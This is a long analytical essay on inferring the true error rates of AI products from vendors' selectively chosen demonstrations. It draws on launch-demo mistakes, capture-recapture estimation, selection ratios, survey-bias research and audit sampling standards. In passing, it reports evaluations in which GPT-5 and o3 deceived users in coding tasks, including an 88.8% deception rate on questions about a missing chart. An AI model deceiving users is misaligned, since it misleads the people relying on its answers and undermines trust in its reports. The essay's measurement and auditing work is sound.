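Two charts in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch livestream on 7 August 2025 were wrong. One compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs described earlier. The bars for 69.1% and 30.8% had the same height, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%, as FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out. The other chart measured how often models deceived users in coding tasks. It showed 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for the older o3, but GPT-5 had the shorter bar. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, the corrected figure for GPT-5 was 16.5%, which matches the bar.

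The first chart's numbers were correct but its bars were drawn wrong, while the second had a wrong number on a correctly drawn bar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same account and blamed human error by tired staff working late. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* notes that outsiders have to take his word for this, since a company would hardly want to admit that its new model had caused the errors at its own launch.

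If Altman is right, the charts aren't outputs of the model, so GPT-5's displayed error rate should exclude them from both the errors and the total. They are still evidence of how carefully OpenAI checked its launch material. The second chart also conflicted with the company's own announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), which said that the model was less deceptive than o3 "across the board". Comparing a vendor's statements with each other takes little effort and requires no outside source.

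During the same livestream, GPT-5 coded an animated demonstration of the Bernoulli effect (the drop in pressure where a fluid speeds up). Marcus, in *GPT-5 Overdue, Overhyped and Underwhelming*, reports that users of the forum Hacker News "brutally dissected" it. Marcus is a long-standing critic of language models, and a checker would need to examine the physics before counting the demonstration as an error. If the critics were right, this error counts against the model, unlike those in the charts. Someone who read only Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* could easily blame GPT-5 for the charts.

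It isn't always clear whether the model wrote the text shown in a demonstration. In a 2025 Super Bowl advertisement, Google's Gemini appeared to write a product description for a Wisconsin cheese shop, including the claim that Gouda makes up 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. Google told Fortune (2025) that the AI "didn't hallucinate, it drew on a website that was wrong". But a person had written the text years earlier, according to Android Central's *Google's incorrect Gemini response was actually faked entirely for Super Bowl ad*. The Gouda figure is a wrong output for a customer if Gemini repeated it from a website, but if a person wrote it, the advertisement is a staged demonstration and the figure is not evidence of Gemini's error rate.

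Google changed the advertisement after journalists asked about it, and OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post. Checkers should therefore save a copy of each demonstration on launch day.

A Google video from May 2024 mixes the two kinds of mistake. A photographer asks Gemini why the lever on a film camera won't move all the way, and Gemini lists several suggestions. The video highlights the worst one, opening the back of the camera, which would ruin the film. PetaPixel's *Google's New Gemini AI Confidently Gives Wrong Camera Advice* (2024) credits The Verge with noticing this and attributes the highlighting to Gemini, but a video editor could have added it. If so, the model gave one bad suggestion among several, and the editor made it look like the answer.

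### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Checkers usually find only some of the errors. Some claims, such as Bing's statement that a Mexico City nightclub was popular with the young, have no good source to check them against. Journalists may stop once they have found one error worth reporting. A famous company's showcase may also have more known errors than an obscure competitor's simply because more people checked it.

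Two people who check the same showcase independently can estimate how many errors they both missed by using capture-recapture, a method for counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 8 errors, the other finds 6, and 4 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 8, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all errors, then those 6 errors are half of the total, which must be about 12. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

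*N* ≈ (8 × 6) / 4 = 12

Together the reviewers found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different errors, which leaves about 2 of the estimated 12 unfound. If the showcase contained 200 claims, counting those 2 would raise its error rate from 5% to 6%.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error if the first reviewer found it. This is rarely quite true, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose a showcase has 20 errors. Five are so obvious that every reviewer finds them, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding each of the other 15. On average, each reviewer will find 8 errors, and 5.6 of these will be found by both, so together they will find about 10 different errors. The formula then gives a total of about 11, which implies that only one error remains unfound when nearly ten do.

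The overlap is also too large if the reviewers see each other's work. Other researchers found errors in the Bing demonstration, and one accused Brereton of plagiarism. Brereton denied it and said they had all had the same idea, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*. If one reviewer had copied from another, the overlap between their lists would be weak evidence of how many errors they both missed.

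Other failures push the estimate up. If one reviewer concentrates on financial figures and the other on travel advice, their lists will share few errors, and the formula will overestimate the total. False alarms have a similar effect because they usually appear on only one list, so the reviewers should settle disputed cases before doing the calculation.

Chance also affects the estimate when the numbers are this small. Even if there are exactly 12 errors and two independent reviewers find 8 and 6 of them, the reviewers will have 4 in common only about 45% of the time. An overlap of 3 would give an estimated total of 16, with 5 unfound, while an overlap of 5 would suggest that almost none remained. The estimate is still better than assuming that the reviewers found everything, but it should have a wide margin of error.

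### Why an error survived

What an error implies about the product depends partly on why it was still in the demonstration when the public saw it.

The simplest explanation is that nobody at the company noticed the mistake. This seems likely for Bard and SearchGPT, where the right answer was available and the companies had good reason to avoid embarrassment. It may also apply to some of the withdrawn mathematics manuscripts discussed later. If nobody noticed, the vendor's selection probably did little to reduce such errors, as with the factual mistakes in GPT-2's samples. Customers will also struggle to spot them, since they usually have less time to check than a company preparing a launch.

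Alternatively, the vendor may have seen the error and tolerated it. After Brereton's post, Microsoft said it expected that the system "may make mistakes during this preview period". OpenAI called SearchGPT an initial prototype. Both companies said this after outsiders had found the errors, so their statements don't show that anyone had seen those mistakes before publication. If a vendor knowingly publishes a wrong answer, it may have had no better one to show, or it may consider such mistakes too common to worry about. Either would suggest a high error rate on that kind of task.

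A vendor can't withdraw a bad output at a live event. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Model Gemini Stumbles Twice During Live Demo* describes how Gemini failed twice on stage in 2024. Failing a task that the presenter has probably rehearsed is a bad sign, although a crowded venue's network can cause failures that a customer wouldn't see.

Finally, a vendor may disclose a failure on purpose to explain the product's limits. OpenAI did something like this when it published the 88.8% deception rate on questions about a missing chart, described earlier. Counting such examples as mistakes the vendor missed would be unfair.

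A single confirmed error in a recorded demonstration shows that the failure can occur, at least with that prompt and version, and that the vendor either missed it or knowingly let it through. It doesn't show how often the model is wrong, because a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time and one that is wrong 40% of the time could both have given Bard's answer about the telescope. Several errors in one answer add less evidence than they seem to. Bing's seven wrong or unsupported claims about Gap came from one attempt to summarize one document, so they may share a single cause.

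### Testing a suspected pattern

In the errors from 2023 and 2024, the AI search tools seem to have attached a real figure to the wrong thing. Bing presented an unadjusted margin as an adjusted one, and SearchGPT presented the box office's closing dates as the festival's dates. Such tools may often make this kind of mistake, but the idea came from these errors, so they can't also confirm it. A few errors will fit many descriptions, such as "mistakes about dates", "mistakes about finance" or "mistakes in long documents", and some of these will fit by luck.

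*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a procedure called JANUS for checking such patterns. It starts with a list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into two sets. In the first set, it compares the model's error rates on questions with and without each property. It then randomly shuffles the yes/no labels and repeats the comparison many times to see how large a difference can arise by chance. Properties that stand out from these chance differences are tested on the second set, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points.

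JANUS worked when the researchers built a large difference into the questions. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to find project codes in linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when getting from a project to its code took three lookups, and 7.5% wrong when it took one. The difference was 67 percentage points in the first set of questions and 48 in the second.

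The results were different on LongBench v2, an existing test of how well models answer questions about long texts. In one analysis, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points in the first set, but none passed the full procedure. The largest difference was for texts with many names and similar phrases, where the error rate was 36 points lower in the first set but only 5 points lower in the second. A difference of at least 36 points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if only one property were tested, but the standard correction for testing 34 raises this figure to 28%.

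A pattern that fails the test may still be real. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed true differences of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time, and reached 80% only when the difference was roughly 36 to 47 points. It did no better than ordinary statistical tests on the same data, so a checker can use those instead, as long as the final check uses fresh questions.

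An outsider who suspects that a search tool is especially bad at financial reports should write that guess down, exclude the launch errors, and test the guess with new questions about financial reports and about other documents. If the true error rates were 25% for financial reports and 10% for other documents, a standard statistical test with 100 questions of each kind would detect the difference about four times in five.

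## Calculating what the mistakes imply about the true error rate

Suppose the checkers agree that exactly one of the vendor's twenty answers is wrong, so the displayed error rate, *d*, is 5%. Calculating the deployed error rate, *e*, requires an assumption about how strongly the vendor favoured correct answers. Depending on that assumption, the same showcase could come from a product that is wrong 5% or 84% of the time.

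### The selection ratio

The selection ratio, *r*, is how many times more likely the vendor is to show a correct output than a wrong one. Suppose a model produces 190 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. The vendor publishes one in ten of the correct answers and one in a hundred of the wrong ones, so *r* is 10. Readers see 19 correct answers and one wrong one, an error rate of 5%, although the model was wrong 34% of the time.

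The general formula is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that an output is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. An error rate of 5% corresponds to odds of 1/19. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds that an output is wrong if the vendor showed it:

odds(wrong, given shown) = odds(wrong) × P(shown, if wrong) / P(shown, if correct)

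The left side is odds(*d*), the first term on the right is odds(*e*), and the remaining fraction is 1/*r*. Multiplying both sides by *r* gives:

odds(*e*) = *r* × odds(*d*)

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a rate. The table applies the formula to one error in twenty. Its last column assumes that the vendor discards every error its reviewers notice and picks at random from what is left, so *r* is one divided by the share of errors the reviewers miss.

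| Selection ratio *r* | Deployed error rate *e* | Share of errors the reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | none |
| 2 | 9.5% | half |
| 10 | 34% | 90% |
| 100 | 84% | 99% |

A ratio of 10 therefore doesn't require trickery, because reviewers who catch nine errors in ten are just doing their job well. The ratio will probably be lower for factual mistakes than for garbled sentences, as with GPT-2's samples.

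The same selection method can also produce different values of *r* for different models. Suppose a vendor tries each task ten times and shows a wrong answer only if all ten tries fail. If the tries are independent, *r* is about 80 for a model that is wrong 70% of the time and more than 70,000 for one that is wrong 30% of the time. An outsider who knows the vendor's selection method should use it to calculate the true error rate directly instead of guessing *r*.

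### Outside facts that could narrow the ratio

A reader can't tell from a demonstration what share of its outputs the vendor published. A vendor whose product is wrong 5% of the time might publish its first twenty answers, one of them wrong. A vendor whose product is wrong half the time could pick out nineteen correct answers and one wrong one, and the two showcases might look identical. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) analyses this kind of imitation, using a model in which someone with a large set of results drops some of them until the rest look like the complete results of a better product. The remaining set is smaller, but a reader who doesn't know the original size can't tell how many results are missing. A few errors in a showcase are therefore weak evidence of honesty, because a vendor imitating a better product would include the few errors expected in that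 product's unselected outputs.

In medicine, researchers could measure a selection ratio because a regulator had the complete list of trials. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a comparison of antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with those in journals. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 were published, compared with only 14 of the 36 with negative or questionable results. A positive trial was therefore about 2.5 times as likely to be published as one of the others.

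This ratio understates how much journal readers were misled, because 11 of those 14 articles presented their results as positive. Only 3 of the 51 published trials, or 6%, looked unfavourable, while the true share was 49%. Together, the two distortions reduced the apparent odds of an unfavourable result by a factor of about 15. Something similar could happen with AI products if a checker accepts the vendor's claim that an output succeeded.

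Outsiders have no such register for AI demonstrations, but the vendor's records could partly substitute for one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how developers should report tests of their models, includes questions about whether developers evaluated earlier versions without reporting the results, and how they deal with the "file-drawer" risk that unfavourable results stay private. It also mentions publishing a hash (a short code computed from a document) of a private test plan, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed the plan. These disclosures wouldn't give an exact value of *r*, but a complete list of attempts would limit how much selection was possible.

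An outsider with access to the product can estimate part of the ratio by rerunning the prompts. If ten runs of each of the twenty prompts produce 40 wrong answers out of 200, the odds of error are 0.25, compared with 1/19 in the showcase, and *r* is about 5. This estimate covers the choice among outputs, not the choice of prompts. It is also very imprecise because the showcase contained only one error. That source of uncertainty alone means the true ratio could be anything from slightly below 1 to almost 200.

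If these facts aren't available, an outsider can choose a plausible range for *r* and calculate *e* at both ends. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) used nearly the same method to estimate how many people had COVID-19 when only a few, mostly those with symptoms, had been tested. It set limits on how much infection raised the odds of getting tested. When tests are perfect and few people take them, its formula reduces to the one above with infection in place of error, except that infection makes a person more likely to be tested, while an error makes an example less likely to be shown.

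Stoye also set limits on the share of infections that the tests detected. The equivalent for a demonstration is the share of errors that the checkers found. If they found only 80% of the errors, an apparent displayed rate of 5% is really 6.25%. With *r* = 10, the deployed rate is then 40% instead of 34%, so missed errors that change *d* only slightly can change the estimated deployed rate by more.

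### A showcase without errors

If a random sample of *n* outputs contains no errors, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit for the error rate at about 3/*n*. When each output independently has probability *e* of being wrong, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives the limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. If none of 300 patients has had a particular complication, the 95% upper limit for its rate is about 1%.

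When a vendor publishes 300 flawless answers, the rule's limit of 1% applies only to *d*, the rate at which errors get past the vendor's selection. The limit for *e* is about 9% if *r* is 10, 50% if *r* is 100, and 91% if *r* is 1,000. With enough attempts, a vendor could publish 300 correct answers from a product that is usually wrong. The showcase puts no limit on *r*, and therefore no useful limit on *e*.

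Drug regulators draw a similar distinction. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, companies can use 3/*n* as an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that did not occur among the *n* patients they studied. But official guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. The rule can also make a side effect look more common than it is, since the true rate may be far below the limit.

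### Differences between the tasks shown and the tasks in use

The calculations so far assume that the showcase has the same task mix as real use. Suppose instead that the vendor shows only easy tasks, on which the model is wrong 2% of the time, and that 30% of customers' tasks are hard ones, on which it is wrong 20% of the time. The deployed error rate is the weighted average:

*e* = (0.7 × 2%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 7.4%

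Even if the vendor published every answer the model gave to the easy tasks, without screening any, the showcase would understate the deployed error rate as much as a selection ratio of about 4 would.

Now suppose the vendor shows only the hard tasks, perhaps to impress specialists. One in five displayed answers is wrong, while customers still get wrong answers in 7.4% of cases. Anyone who assumed the displayed answers were the product's best would conclude that it is much less reliable than it is.

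The gap between kinds of task can be larger than in this example. In the table look-up test described earlier, Repantis and colleagues found error rates of 65% on three-step questions and 7.5% on one-step questions. A set with equal numbers of each gives an overall error rate of 36%. In an office where only one question in ten takes three steps and the rest take one, the rate would be about 13%.

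To correct for both problems, an outsider should apply the selection ratio to each kind of task separately, then average the results, weighting each kind by its share of real use. If the 2% on easy tasks had come from a selection with *r* = 2, the true rate on those tasks would be about 3.9% and the overall rate about 8.7%. This works only for the kinds of task the vendor showed. The 20% can't be estimated from a showcase of easy tasks and would have to come from another source.

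### When the displayed rate is a lower limit

People often assume that a product must perform worse in use than in its own advertising. That is guaranteed if three conditions hold:

1. For each kind of task, the vendor was at least as likely to show a correct output as a wrong one (*r* ≥ 1).
2. The tasks in the showcase were, on average, no harder for the model than those in real use.
3. Customers get the same version of the product with the same settings and tools, and the checkers count errors in the same way for both.

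Under the first condition, the showcase's error rate, *d*, is no higher than the error rate of unselected outputs for the same tasks. Under the second, that rate is no higher than the error rate in real use, *e*. So *d* can't exceed *e*.

The first condition fails when a vendor publishes a failure on purpose, as OpenAI did with the questions about a missing chart. It could also fail if the vendor picks the most striking answers and made-up answers tend to be more striking. Difficult mathematics problems may violate the second condition, and a video recorded on an early version may violate the third. In such cases the displayed rate may still be below the deployed rate, but an outsider can't assume that it is.

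In this argument, *d* is the rate at which the vendor's process would let errors through in the long run. Even when all three conditions hold, twenty answers give only a rough estimate of that rate. If *d* were only 0.26%, 5% of twenty-answer showcases would still contain at least one error. One error in twenty therefore puts the 95% lower limit on *d* at about 0.3%, well below the observed rate of 5%. Five errors in twenty would raise the limit to about 10%. These figures assume that errors occur independently, so several mistakes with a common cause, like Bing's in the Gap summary, should count as little more than one.

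Selective reporting weakens the lower limit further. Suppose a reporter watches forty demonstrations of twenty answers each, and every vendor lets errors through at a rate of 0.26%. About two of the demonstrations will contain an error, and the reporter will write about those two. A reader who applies the calculation to them alone will overstate the evidence, because the other 38 went unreported.

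### Why more examples don't cure selection

A vendor could answer the complaint about small numbers by publishing 10,000 examples instead of twenty. This would measure *d* very precisely without bringing it any closer to *e*. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between the average of any sample and the average of the population it came from. For error rates, it becomes:

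*d* − *e* = correlation × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × standard deviation

Here *N* is the number of outputs in the population and *n* is the number in the showcase. The correlation is between two yes/no variables, whether the vendor published an output and whether that output is wrong. The standard deviation is √(*e*(1 − *e*)). The formula needs no assumptions about how the vendor selected the outputs, because it is only a rearrangement of the definition of a correlation.

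Suppose a product has given a million answers, of which 200,000 are wrong, and the vendor publishes 10,000, of which 1,000 are wrong. The true error rate is 20% and the displayed rate is 10%. The square root is √99, or about 9.95, and the standard deviation is 0.4. The correlation must therefore be about −0.025:

−0.025 × 9.95 × 0.4 ≈ −0.10

In this example, a correlation of only −0.025 halves the apparent error rate. Meng points out that correlations between yes/no facts can't be large when one of them is rare. Even if the vendor had published no errors, the correlation would be only −0.05.

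An analyst who mistook the 10,000 answers for a random sample would report an error rate between 9.4% and 10.6%, a narrow range far from the true rate. Measured by average squared error, the published answers estimate the true rate about as accurately as a random sample of 16 would. The selection ratio in this example is 2.25, and as long as the vendor keeps to it, the displayed rate stays at 10% however many answers it publishes. The ratio has to fall only after the vendor has published about 889,000 of the million answers and has no more correct ones to add.

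Meng's own example comes from the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. Meng calculates that with a correlation this size, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed the true result. The responses alone weren't enough because they left out everyone who didn't respond, just as a showcase leaves out the outputs the vendor didn't show. Meng suggests using correlations from past elections as a starting point for the next one. A buyer could do the same with *r* if someone had audited the vendor's previous product.

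### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) applied Meng's formula to three surveys that asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination. The official count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provided a check on the surveys' results.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
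|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. It recruited its panel from a sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were so narrow that they had essentially no chance of containing it. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

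The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination partly because it had too few people without a university degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and did not adjust for this. But the Census survey did adjust for education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Similarly, adjusting a showcase for task mix corrects the balance between payroll and travel questions, but not the vendor's preference for correct answers within each group.

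The errors in the two large surveys also grew from a few points in January to their levels in May, so the surveys overstated the increase in vaccinations. Comparing a vendor's successive showcases could mislead in the same way. If the displayed error rate falls from 10% to 5% while the selection ratio rises from 2 to 5, the deployed error rate rises from about 18% to 21%.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply that defends the Facebook survey, objects that the framework accounts only for sampling bias and not for other errors. It argues that the correlation can change without the sampling getting worse. Meng's paper partly accepts this, because it applies the formula only where the recorded answers can be trusted. If a grader marked an AI's wrong answers as correct, the resulting gap would look like an effect of selection. The objection affects the explanation of what caused the 17-point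 error more than the estimate of its size.

The direction of the error isn't always predictable either. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59. Of the 29 that differed significantly from the records, 24 were too high and 5 too low. But seven of the eight earliest surveys were below the official figures, so someone who had seen only those eight might have corrected later surveys in the wrong direction. The vendor's wish to look good is at least a reason to expect that *r* is above 1 for a demonstration.

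### Limits that need no assumption about selection

Sometimes an outsider can't defend any assumption about how the vendor chose which outputs to show. For such cases, Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calculates bounds by supposing first that all the missing outcomes were favourable, and then that none were. If the vendor made 2,000 attempts and showed twenty, one of them wrong, the other 1,980 could all be right or all be wrong, so the share of wrong outputs among the attempts is between 0.05% and 99.05%.

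This range is almost useless, but we can't narrow it using only the showcase and the attempt count without further assumptions. It narrows quickly when the vendor leaves out fewer attempts. If there were only 25 attempts, between one and six were wrong, so the range is 4% to 24%. Both ranges apply only to the vendor's attempts. Customers of a popular product generate vastly more outputs than any showcase contains, and the range for those outputs is practically 0% to 100%.

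Narrowing the range requires assumptions, and stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Manski and Molinari (2020) show in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* that even a modest assumption can narrow the range considerably. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had been tested. Without assumptions about everyone else, the range for the infection rate was at least 98 percentage points wide in each place, even with perfectly accurate tests. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This lowered the upper limit to 52% in Illinois, 65% in New York and 51% in Italy, even allowing for inaccurate tests.

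The equivalent assumption for a demonstration is that the outputs left out were wrong at least as often as those shown. This raises the lower limit on the error rate instead of reducing the upper one, because vendors select outputs to hide errors, whereas doctors select patients for testing to find infections. If one of twenty outputs shown is wrong and the vendor made 2,000 attempts, the range becomes 5% to 99%.

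Assumptions can also determine the answer almost regardless of the data. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were actually infected. Stoye objected that this kept the upper limit on the infection rate at 40% or more even if every test came back negative. Similarly, someone who assumes that between 5% and 30% of the unseen outputs are wrong will get roughly that range for the error rate whatever the showcase contains.

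### How much a demonstration should change an estimate

Buyers can still learn something about error rates from demonstrations, because they usually know something about similar products and can combine that knowledge with a plausible range for *r*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such knowledge openly, particularly when a sample contains no errors. Supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting answers. After twenty random outputs without an error, two common choices give average error rates of 4.5% and 2.4%.

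Suppose a buyer thinks, from experience with other assistants, that the deployed error rate is equally likely to be 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, an average of about 19%. For each rate, the selection formula gives the chance that a shown answer is wrong, which the buyer can use to calculate the chance of seeing a given number of errors in twenty independent answers. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the rates that made the observed number more likely. The table shows the buyer's new average.

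| Buyer's view of *r* | No errors in 20 | One error in 20 | Five errors in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 8% | 24% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% | 36% |
| 10 | 14% | 24% | 40% |
| 50 | 18% | 29% | 40% |
| 2, 10 or 50, equally likely | 15% | 20% | 36% |

The last row is the most realistic, since few buyers would know *r*. One error in twenty moves this buyer's estimate only from 19% to 20%, while a flawless showcase lowers it to 15%. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine: if the healthiest patients receive a treatment, good results become more likely but count for less as evidence that it works.

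Five errors in twenty raise the estimate much more, to 36%. A vendor that screens its outputs would rarely publish so many mistakes unless its product made a great many. The estimate can't exceed 40% only because the buyer ruled out higher rates at the start. A deliberately hard set of tasks could also explain the errors, so the buyer should check the task mix before relying on this figure.

The results depend on the buyer's choices, and someone who expected more honest vendors would include values of *r* closer to 1. There is some reason to do so, since Farina and colleagues found that a minority of senders in the urn experiment consistently held back misleading balls.

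Learning how the vendor chose the demonstrations would help this buyer more than seeing them did. If the buyer learned from the vendor's records that *r* was about 2, the estimate after one error in twenty would fall from 20% to 12%.

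## Drawing a random sample from the product as people use it

A buyer who draws outputs at random from real use doesn't need to guess a selection ratio, because the vendor's preferences don't affect which outputs the checkers see. Financial auditors also rely on samples, because they can't examine every invoice a company has issued. They test some invoices and draw a conclusion about the rest, and their professional standards specify which ways of choosing invoices justify that conclusion.

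### What auditing standards allow

Auditors in many countries follow ISA 530, an international standard on sampling. The Irish edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), published by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, defines statistical sampling as selecting items at random and using probability theory to evaluate the results. The British edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), has the same definition.

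The simplest method is to number the items and have a computer pick some at random. An auditor can also take every fiftieth item from a random starting point, but this skews the sample if the list repeats at a matching interval. Suppose an office's software sends an assistant 25 requests every night, and the last is always for a summary. Depending on the starting point, the sample would contain either only summaries or none.

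Someone who scrolls through a log and clicks on answers without any system is selecting haphazardly. IAASA, the Irish audit regulator, accepts this when the auditor relies on professional judgement, but not for statistical sampling. *AS 2315*, from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also accepts haphazard selection for checking the items in an account. A haphazard sample can therefore inform a judgement about the population, but it can't support a confidence interval, because nobody knows how likely each item was to be picked. People scrolling through AI answers will probably stop more often at long or odd ones.

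Auditors also select some items deliberately, for instance because they look suspicious or have gone wrong before. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the results of such targeted checks "cannot be projected to the entire population". OpenAI's tests on conversations that users had flagged as wrong are targeted checks, and so is a vendor's showcase. Checking a block of consecutive items, such as every answer from one Monday, is also a poor basis for a conclusion about the year, because neighbouring items tend to be similar.

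Even a random sample can mislead by chance. Auditors call this sampling risk, the risk that their conclusion differs from the one they would have reached by testing every item in the same way. A buyer might accept a product that makes too many mistakes or reject one that is good enough. Auditors worry more about wrongly accepting, because a wrong rejection usually just leads to more checks.

Before drawing the sample, the auditor sets a tolerable error rate, the highest rate they will accept. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable if the auditor is relying heavily on the sample, and 10% or more if there is other evidence. For an AI product, the tolerable rate depends largely on whether a person reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

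Two smaller rules are also useful for AI. If documents for a selected item are missing and no other check is possible, IAASA requires the auditor to count the item as an error. Suppose a buyer samples 200 answers and finds 8 wrong, but can't check another 6 because the attachments are gone. The error rate in the sample is between 4% and 7%, and the rule gives the cautious figure of 7%. Auditors may dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare cases, after extra work to show that it doesn't represent the rest. Vendors that call a reported mistake an isolated glitch have seldom published such evidence.

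### How many outputs to check

The calculation behind the rule of three gives how large an error-free sample must be to rule out a given error rate with 95% confidence. It takes 59 outputs to rule out a rate of 5% or more, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The PCAOB gives an example close to the first of these. If the tolerable rate is 5% and an auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. If there are two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. The arithmetic supports the second conclusion, since a process that goes wrong 5% of the time would produce two or fewer errors in 60 items about 42% of the time.

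Requiring a perfect sample can reject good products. An assistant with a 1% error rate would fail the 59-output test 45% of the time. The buyer can reduce this risk by checking more outputs and allowing a few errors. In every test in the table, a product with a 5% error rate has less than a 5% chance of passing.

| Errors allowed | Outputs to check | Chance that a product with a 1% error rate passes |
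|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The buyer has to choose a row before starting. If they check 59 outputs, find one error and only then decide to continue to 93, a product with a 5% error rate gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing to about 7.5%.

Often a buyer wants an estimate of the error rate instead of a pass or fail. Suppose 12 of 100 randomly drawn answers are wrong. The best estimate is 12%, and one standard way to get a 95% confidence interval is to find every value of *e* that is close enough to 12% to be plausible:

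|0.12 − *e*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/100)

The right side is about 5 points at *e* = 7% and about 7.8 points at *e* = 19.8%. In both cases, that is the distance from *e* to 12%. The interval therefore runs from about 7% to 20%. Halving its width would take about four times as many answers. For example, 48 errors in 400 answers give an interval of 9% to 16%.

Population size hardly matters unless the population is small. A random sample of 100 gives nearly the same precision whether it is drawn from an office's 4,000 answers or a product's four billion.

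### Choosing the sampling frame

The sampling frame determines which error rate a random sample estimates. For a general claim about a product, the best frame is the vendor's usage logs, because they record what customers asked. A random sample of the logs estimates the average error rate across all logged use, so heavy users count for more than light ones.

Logs can be incomplete, and an auditor won't discover missing entries by sampling the ones that are there. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that fails to record some of its sales. An auditor can find the missing sales by starting from the shipping documents instead of the sales ledger. With an AI product, the auditor could start from billing records, or from customers' copies of their conversations, and check that each one appears in the log. When auditors rely on data produced by the company, the PCAOB requires them to test the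 data's accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over both.

Outsiders without access to the logs can use conversations that people have donated or made public. OpenAI tested this approach with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of a chatbot. It had a model write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations and used the results to predict how often undesired behaviour would occur in ChatGPT. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, these errors would give predictions of about 4 or 24 from the public conversations and about 6 or 18 from the private ones. The public data would still distinguish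 a rare problem from a common one. Factual errors could be harder to predict this way if they depend more on what people ask about.

A company deciding whether to buy an assistant is better off sampling from its own work. If it hasn't started using the assistant, it can draw 100 questions at random from last year's customer emails and put them to a trial version. After a few months of use it can sample from its own logs, but staff soon stop giving the assistant the kinds of task it gets wrong, so the error rate in the logs may fall even if the model hasn't improved. The emails don't have this bias because they were written before staff began using the assistant.

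Researchers can also write the questions themselves, which requires no private data and lets everyone see what they asked. But a random sample from a list of test questions estimates the error rate only for that list.

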